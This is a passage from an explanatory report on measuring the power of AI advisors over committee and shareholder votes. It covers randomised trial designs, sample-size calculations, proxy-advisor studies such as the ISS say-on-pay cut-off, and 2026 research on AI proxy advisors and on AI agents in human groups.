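| 0.2 | 82.5 per cent | 9.4 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 63 per cent | 6.6 | 1 in 66 |

A board that treats fourteen matching recommendations as fourteen separate confirmations would therefore be badly overconfident. Li and Hai measured higher correlations between real models than either value in the simulation, though on different tasks and at different levels of accuracy. Sasahara and colleagues also cite an audit by Kohli (2026), which found that nine leading AI models on an evaluation panel were worth only about two independent votes.

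A shortage of disagreement can have causes other than correlation. Suppose the 14 advisors err independently, but each is right 51 per cent of the time on the hard half of the questions and 89 per cent of the time on the easy half. Their average accuracy is still 70 per cent, yet the panel splits on only 73 per cent of the questions. Positive correlation doesn't always reduce splits either. Sasahara and colleagues construct a panel of four with positively correlated errors that splits on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 26 per cent under independence. They recommend adjusting for question difficulty and each advisor's accuracy before interpreting the split rate.

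Li and Hai's correlations also combine question difficulty with other causes. Models can err together because a question is hard for all of them or because their training shares a flaw. The cause makes no difference for predicting a committee's errors, but it matters to a board that wants to know whether buying a system from another developer would help. A new system might avoid a shared flaw, but the hard questions would still be hard for it.

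Correlation between AI advisors also affects how much control the human members keep. In the earlier example, A, B and C follow two advisors when the advisors agree, and each member tosses a separate coin when the advisors disagree. Suppose each advisor is right 80 per cent of the time. If the advisors err independently, they agree on 68 per cent of proposals, and each member's own opinion has a power of 0.16. With a latent correlation of 0.6, they agree on 80 per cent, and each member's power falls to 0.10. The advisors' joint influence, measured by reversing both recommendations, rises from 0.68 to 0.80. Reversing only one recommendation gives 0.50 in either case, so testing each advisor separately would not reveal the increase.

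## Estimating the advisor's power in a real committee

Ordinary minutes don't show whether members followed the advisor or already agreed with it, so a board that wants to measure its advisor's power has to vary the advice or record members' opinions beforehand. The strongest design is to randomise what the advisor recommends. The next strongest is to randomise whether members hear the advice, followed by recording their votes before and after they hear it, comparing cases just above and below a cut-off in the advisor's own rules, and, weakest of all, comparing how often the advisor and the committee agree.

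### Randomising what the advisor recommends

For each proposal, a coin toss determines whether the AI recommends yes or no, and the members vote as usual. The share of proposals that pass after a yes, minus the share that pass after a no, estimates the reversal effect. Since the coin toss doesn't depend on a proposal's merits, the members' own opinions are about the same in both groups and cancel out.

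The board first has to decide what a reversed recommendation contains, because an AI normally gives reasons. If only the last line changes from yes to no, the trial measures how many members rely on that line. If the AI writes the best case it can for the assigned side, the trial measures how far its arguments can move the result. Either way, the analyst should record what the AI would have recommended without the coin toss, to calculate separate following rates for its normal advice and the opposite advice.

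The main danger is that the trial changes what it measures. About half of the recommendations contradict the AI's normal output, so members may notice that the advice has become worse and stop following it. The trial then underestimates the AI's power in ordinary use. Decisions can also affect each other, since a board that buys one company on random advice may have no money left for the next.

A board with two AI systems, or two versions of one system, can avoid most of the bad advice by asking both and tossing a coin to decide which recommendation the members see. When the systems disagree, the coin toss in effect chooses between yes and no, and each answer comes with the arguments its system would normally give. When they agree, the decision adds nothing to the estimate. If they agree three times out of four, the board needs 320 decisions to get 80 useful ones. The estimate applies only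 to proposals on which the systems disagree, which are probably the harder ones.

### Randomising whether the members hear it

In this design, the AI writes a recommendation for every proposal and seals it in an envelope. A coin toss decides whether the members open the envelope before or after the vote. When they open it after the vote, the result can match the recommendation only through shared opinion or chance. The average removal effect is the rate of agreement when members open the envelope before the vote, minus the rate when they open it after.

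In the earlier committee, members follow the advisor a quarter of the time. When they don't follow it, they share its opinion a third of the time and otherwise toss a coin, so without the advice each member agrees with it two times out of three. The committee's results match the recommendations in 84 per cent of the opened cases and 74 per cent of the unopened ones, so the removal effect is 0.10. The reversal effect is 0.34, which is more than double the removal effect.

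Members may also get advice in the unopened cases, for example by asking a chatbot at home. If they do so in a quarter of these cases and the measured effect is 0.15, the effect of hearing the advice is about 0.15/0.75 = 0.20, provided the chatbot gives the same advice. Members must know that a coin toss decided whether they would hear the recommendation, because otherwise they may think it was withheld for a reason. Finally, members who expect to vote without advice half the time may study the papers more carefully than if they always received it.

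### How many decisions a trial needs

To detect a difference between two pass rates, p₁ and p₀, a trial needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)]/(p₁ − p₀)²

decisions in each group, or arm. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent if the advisor has no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial a power of 80 per cent, which is its chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size.

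With a reversal effect of 0.3, a proposal might pass 65 per cent of the time after a yes and 35 per cent after a no. The formula gives 7.85 · 0.455/0.09, or about 40 decisions per arm. Smaller effects need far more:

| Reversal effect | Decisions per arm if the recommendation is random | Decisions per arm if hearing it is random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 55 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 167 |
| 0.2 | 95 | 385 |
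| 0.1 | 389 | 1,562 |

The last column is based on how often the result matches the recommendation and assumes that members toss fair coins when they hear no advice. Its numbers are about four times as large because the removal effect is then only half the reversal effect. For very small trials, the formula gives slightly too few decisions. For the committee that follows its advisor half the time, with a reversal effect of 0.69, an exact calculation shows that ten decisions per arm are enough.

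A board that decides five proposals a month would need 16 months to detect an effect of 0.3 and 13 years to detect one of 0.1. It would need longer if it randomised whole meetings instead of single proposals, because decisions from the same meeting tend to resemble each other. With five decisions per meeting and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the number of proposals needed to detect an effect of 0.3 grows by a factor of 1 + 4 · 0.1 = 1.4, from 40 to 56 per arm.

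A small trial that finds no effect is only weak evidence that the advisor has no power. With 20 decisions per arm and pass rates near one half, the 95 per cent interval extends about 0.31 on either side of the estimate, so a board could measure an effect of zero while its advisor was changing three results in ten.

### Votes before and after the advice

Members can also vote privately, hear the advice and vote again. In the following-rate model, a member who at first disagreed with the recommendation switches to it with probability f. The share of such members who switch is therefore an estimate of f. Members who agreed from the start provide no information about f.

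With this design, three members cast 120 first votes in 40 decisions, and if their opinions are coin tosses, about 60 of these votes go against the recommendation. If 30 of the 60 then switch, f is 0.5, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.37 to 0.63. Under the model, this interval corresponds to a reversal effect between 0.53 and 0.82. A randomised trial would need about twice as many decisions for an interval of similar width, but its result would not depend on the model being right. The interval from this design also assumes that members switch independently of each other, which they may not do if they talk between the two votes.

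People also change their minds without advice. To correct for this, the board can hold some second votes after a pause in which nobody hears the recommendation. Suppose 40 per cent of the members who disagreed with the recommendation switch after hearing it, and 10 per cent switch after the pause alone. Then f + (1 − f) · 0.1 = 0.4, so f is 1/3 instead of 0.4.

Taking a first vote can change the second. Members may be reluctant to switch, especially if their colleagues know how they voted. A member who would normally wait for the AI's summary also has to form an opinion before reading it. A board that usually votes only once may therefore follow its advisor more than the study suggests.

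### Ethics and practice cases

Random advice on real decisions can harm people who never agreed to the trial, such as employees or shareholders, even if the committee's members consented. A board can reduce the harm by leaving out decisions about safety or legal duties, by randomising only when the AI rates the arguments as almost evenly balanced, and by letting someone outside the trial stop it. Each of these restrictions also narrows the set of decisions the estimate describes. The members should know beforehand that some recommendations will be random, though not which ones. Withholding advice is easier to defend than randomising it, at least while nobody knows whether the advice improves decisions.

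Testing the advice on old cases is cheaper and safer than testing it on live ones. The members judge proposals that another board settled years ago, with the names and results removed, and the analyst can reverse the advice without affecting anybody. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar test for AI systems that would vote on behalf of individual investors. Investors would vote on existing shareholder proposals, and the test would check whether the AI predicted their votes. An analyst could add advice to the same sessions and measure how much it changes the votes.

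Practice cases can also distort the estimate, because a member may recognise the case or the AI's training data may include the result. With nothing at stake, members may put in less work and rely more on the advice, or they may enjoy contradicting it. A few randomised low-stakes decisions on the real board would show whether practice cases overstate or understate the advisor's power. Language models that play the members can help an analyst rehearse the study and find mistakes in the design, but their following rate is weak evidence of the rate among the people they imitate.

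### Proxy advisors and the cut-off design

The best-studied advisors without votes are proxy advisors, firms that advise shareholders how to vote at company meetings. The largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), had more than 1,600 institutional clients by 2016. The votes are public and numerous, but researchers could not randomise the recommendations, so they had to look for variation in them that was unrelated to the quality of the proposals.

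Malenko and Shen (2018, a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission enclosing their 2016 article) found such variation in one of ISS's own rules. In 2010 and 2011, ISS screened companies before advising on "say on pay", the shareholders' vote on executives' pay. It closely examined a company's pay practices if its total return to shareholders was below the industry median over both one year and three years. Companies just above the cut-off mostly escaped this review. Companies just below it were hardly different, but they were much more likely to receive a negative recommendation.

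On the researchers' graph, negative recommendations become about 20 percentage points more common just below the cut-off, and support for the pay proposals falls by about 5 points. If the recommendations caused the whole fall, each negative recommendation lowers support by 5/0.20 = 25 points. The formal estimate, from 403 proposals close to the cut-off, is also about 25 points.

The design fails if anything besides the recommendation changes at the cut-off. Shareholders might use the same medians themselves, or companies might manipulate their returns to land on the better side. Malenko and Shen found no unusual cluster of companies just above the cut-off. They also found no jump in support there in 2012, when ISS had stopped using the rule, or in votes on directors, to which the rule never applied. These checks are convincing, but the estimate strictly applies only to companies near the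 median. The sample of 403 proposals is also small, given that falling below the cut-off raises the chance of a negative recommendation by only 15 to 20 percentage points.

That makes the estimate imprecise. Malenko and Shen report that it is significant at the 5 per cent level, which usually implies that it is not significant at the 1 per cent level. If so, the 95 per cent interval runs from at most 6 points to at least 44.

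A 25-point effect means that shareholders holding a quarter of the votes follow ISS. Reversing the recommendation changes a shareholder's probability of voting yes by exactly the following rate f, whatever the shareholder thinks alone, so the average f, weighted by votes, is 0.25. The effect varied widely and was stronger in companies with many small or short-term institutional investors, who have less reason to do their own research. The same may be true of board members who sit on many boards.

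ISS's influence over a quarter of the votes did not often change the result. All 1,764 proposals that ISS supported passed, and so did 227 of the 256 that it opposed. Even if the other 29 all failed because of ISS, its opposition changed at most 11 per cent of these results. With f = 0.25, a negative recommendation defeats a proposal only if the proposal would have received less than 75 per cent with a positive one, and shareholders' support for management was usually too strong for that.

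Passing may be the wrong outcome to measure, however, because the vote on pay is advisory. Malenko and Shen cite a finding by Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch that more than 70 per cent of US companies changed their pay policies after at least 30 per cent of the votes went against them. A proposal whose support drops from 93 to 68 per cent still passes, but the company will probably respond. ISS therefore has much more power over what companies do next than its 29 possible victories suggest.

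### What comparing agreement rates adds

Comparing results after positive and negative recommendations is the easiest study, but it can't separate members who followed the advisor from those who would have voted the same way anyway. *The Power of Proxy Advisors* (Choi, Fisch and Kahan, 2010) shows how much this can matter, using uncontested elections of directors at large US companies in 2005 and 2006. Directors whom the proxy advisor ISS opposed received 20.3 percentage points fewer votes than those it supported. Other commentators had attributed 19 per cent, 30 per cent or even a third of the votes to ISS.

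Choi and colleagues point out that a shareholder may vote as ISS recommends for four reasons:

- the same facts, such as a director's poor attendance, persuade both of them independently;
- the shareholder learns these facts from ISS's report;
- the shareholder chose ISS because its voting policies matched their own;
- the shareholder follows the recommendation without having an opinion.

They regard only the last as full causation, which is a stricter standard than the reversal effect. A fund that hired ISS because it liked the firm's policies would vote differently on a particular director if ISS reversed its recommendation. A fund that reads the report for the facts might also vote differently, since ISS chooses which facts to include. Only the first reason involves no influence.

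To remove the effect of opinions that ISS and shareholders already share, Choi and colleagues added information about the directors and companies to the comparison, including attendance, share returns and investigations by the authorities. The gap for a typical director shrank from 20 points to about 13. They consider this an upper limit on ISS's influence, because their data leave out other facts that both ISS and shareholders can see.

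Their final estimate is that ISS moves 6 to 10 per cent of the votes. According to Malenko and Shen, this estimate rests on the assumption that individual investors vote as institutions would if ISS didn't exist. The assumption is doubtful. *Seven Questions about Proxy Advisors* (Larcker and Tayan, 2024) cites a study by Brav, Cain and Zytnick in which opposition from ISS was associated with a 51 per cent difference in support among institutions but only 2 per cent among individuals. If individuals did vote as institutions would without ISS, ISS would be responsible for nearly all of the difference among institutions. But individuals may pay less attention to bad directors, in which case much of the difference reflects the institutions' own judgement. Larcker and Tayan conclude that ISS influences votes but that researchers have not established by how much.

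In the votes on pay, the agreement between ISS's recommendations and the results apparently didn't overstate its influence. Average support was 93.2 per cent after a positive recommendation and 68.9 per cent after a negative one, a gap of 24 points, close to the cut-off estimate of 25. Malenko and Shen suggest that large investors study each company separately while ISS applies general rules, so the two have little information in common. ISS had argued in 2012 that its recommendations match the votes because many investors share its principles.

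The two studies may conflict less than they seem to from their headline figures. An effect of 10 points lies inside the wide interval around Malenko and Shen's estimate, and they studied votes on pay, whereas Choi and colleagues studied elections of directors several years earlier. The cut-off design is the more trustworthy method because it doesn't depend on listing everything that shareholders care about. Its agreement with the simple comparison is weaker evidence, because the estimate is so imprecise that shared opinion could still explain a considerable part of the gap found in the simple comparison.

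### AI takes over advice on shareholder votes

In 2026, some large investors began to replace proxy advisors with AI. *Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, which manages $4.8 trillion, and Wells Fargo, which manages $2.5 trillion, announced moves to AI-driven platforms. JPMorgan ended its proxy advisor subscriptions in January and began using its own AI to guide its votes, according to *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* (Estin, Capuano and Fallati). In *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (Sadowsky, 2026), a company director argues that the judgement behind such votes has moved into the design of the model and the rules for overriding it.

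An in-house system advises only one investor, so its power cannot exceed that investor's voting power, whereas ISS advises many investors at once. Estin and colleagues expect smaller institutions to use ordinary chatbots, and they expect even the in-house systems to run on a few widely used language models. If so, a few models could influence many shareholders in the same direction, as ISS does now.

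The new studies of AI as a proxy advisor measure how well its recommendations match ISS's or predict votes, rather than how much they change votes. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) gave a language model the text of shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021, management's objections and ISS's published guidelines. Its recommendations matched ISS's 75 per cent of the time, or 72 per cent without the guidelines. They also helped predict how much support a proposal received, even after the researchers controlled for ISS's recommendation.

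The model produced its recommendations years after the votes, so no shareholder had seen them when voting. They are therefore a large set of sealed envelopes. Their association with shareholder support comes entirely from shared opinion or from information about the vote results in the model's training data. In a blog article for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), Lee and Souther identify the model as Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is newer than all of these votes.

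Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Proxy Advisor*, trained a different kind of system to recommend whichever result would raise a company's share price more. In close votes, 53 per cent of results matched its recommendations, compared with 50 per cent for the proxy advisor Glass Lewis and 28 per cent for ISS. The share price did about one percentage point better around the vote when the result matched the AI's recommendation. These figures measure the quality of the recommendations, which again played no part in the votes.

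The 28 per cent is a good example of why agreement is a poor guide to power. As a measure of success, it is 2 · 0.28 − 1 = −0.44, as if shareholders defied ISS. Suppose that ISS moves 25 points of every vote, as it seems to have done on pay. By changing its recommendation, it could then have reversed every close result that went its way, but none that went against it, because the change would only have added votes to the winning side. The reversal effect in these votes would be +0.28. This is only an illustration, because the 25 points come from other votes a decade earlier, and Bakker and colleagues had to infer ISS's recommendations from voting records.

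Estin and colleagues, who work for the communications firm Kekst CNC, asked four AI chatbots for recommendations on contested board elections from 2023 to 2025. On average, the chatbots supported management 37 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for ISS. In well over half of their answers, they cited the recommendation of ISS or Glass Lewis as a deciding factor. An investor who replaces ISS with a chatbot may therefore still be following ISS indirectly. One could measure this by reversing ISS's recommendation in the documents given to the chatbot and seeing whether its answer changes. Kekst CNC advises companies on such contests, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but others can easily check this finding.

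### AI agents in human groups

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, recruited 127 people from Chinese universities for sessions with 24 places, and language models filled the places not taken by people. In each of 40 rounds, the participants formed random pairs, and both partners described the same abstract figure in one sentence. They then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were, which determined their pay. The people knew that a partner might be an AI but not how many AIs there were.

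At the end, the researchers measured how similar the whole group's descriptions had become:

| Share of AI agents | People in the group | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 |
| 12.5 per cent | 21 | 8 per cent higher |
| 33.3 per cent | 16 | 23 per cent lower |
| 50 per cent | 12 | 14.5 per cent lower |
| 75 per cent | 6 | 0.725 |

A few AI agents helped a group to agree, but agreement was harder when agents made up a third or a half of the group. When they made up three quarters, the group agreed again, but it adopted the agents' way of describing the figure. The largely human groups described the figure as something like a sitting rabbit, while the group with 75 per cent agents listed triangles and squares. The people in that group adopted the final description but agreed with it less. Across the groups, people were less willing to copy a description if they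 thought an AI had written it.

Judging by the numbers of people, there was only one session for each share of agents. All 24 participants in a session influence each other, so they are closer to one observation than to 24. If one group included somebody with a memorable description, its result could differ for reasons unrelated to AI. Several more sessions at each share are needed before anyone relies on the pattern in the table.

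The experiment is also weak evidence about the committee of three. Its agents took part as equals rather than advising from outside the group, and its participants earned money for agreeing, whereas board members should vote on the merits. It measured wording and involved no vote. None of these 2026 studies measures how AI advice changes a group's final vote, so they can't be used to estimate a following rate for an AI advisor.

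### Why estimates expire

An AI advisor can change overnight, when its developer releases a new version, whereas a human advisor's opinions usually change slowly. The new version also reaches every member at once. If the members keep following the advice at the same rate, the reversal effect stays the same, even though the advice now causes different proposals to pass. The removal effect can change immediately, because it depends on what the advisor actually recommends.

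Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests how much the version of the AI model can matter. When they switched to a smaller model in the group that was one-third agents, the similarity of the final descriptions rose from 0.534 to 0.725, though they again appear to have run only one session per model. Even an unchanged chatbot may give varying advice. Estin and colleagues repeated identical questions at different times and places, and the same chatbot gave at least one differing answer in 38 per cent of the contests. A study that records only one answer per proposal misses this variation.

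Trust also changes f. Suppose f rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 during a 16-month trial as the members get used to the advisor. The average reversal effect over the trial would be about 0.56, but the effect would have risen from 0.30 at the start to 0.79 by the end, so the average would already understate the advisor's power when the trial finished.

The advisor's rules also change. Malenko and Shen could use their cut-off for only two years before ISS dropped it. To argue that their result still held afterwards, they had to use the simple comparison of votes, which gave a difference of 25 to 29 points in later years. ISS also now leaves more to case-by-case judgement, which gives researchers fewer sharp cut-offs to study. According to Lee and Souther, such judgement applied to nearly 45 per cent of its guidelines on shareholder proposals in 2021, compared with less than 15 per cent in earlier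 years.

A board can keep its estimate current by continually randomising a small share of suitable decisions instead of running one large trial. It can also test each update to the advisor before adopting it, by running the old and new versions and tossing a coin to decide which one the members hear. If the board makes few decisions a year, the estimate will remain imprecise, but the board will still notice a large change.

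### What to report

A figure for an advisor's power means little without the details behind it. Suppose a board randomises 80 recommendations, and 26 of 40 proposals pass after a yes and 14 of 40 after a no. Its report should state:

- The outcome: whether the proposal passed. If the board also recorded individual votes or later action, it should report these separately.
- The comparison: a recommendation of yes against one of no, with the AI arguing for the assigned side. The report should say how the board assigned the recommendations and whether the members knew about the trial.
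- The population of decisions: for example, all spending proposals below a certain amount in 2026, except those concerning safety. It should give the number left out and the reasons.
- The estimate and its interval: a reversal effect of 0.30, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 0.51.
- The model version: the exact name and release of the system, its instructions and settings, the documents it could read, the dates of the trial and any updates during it.
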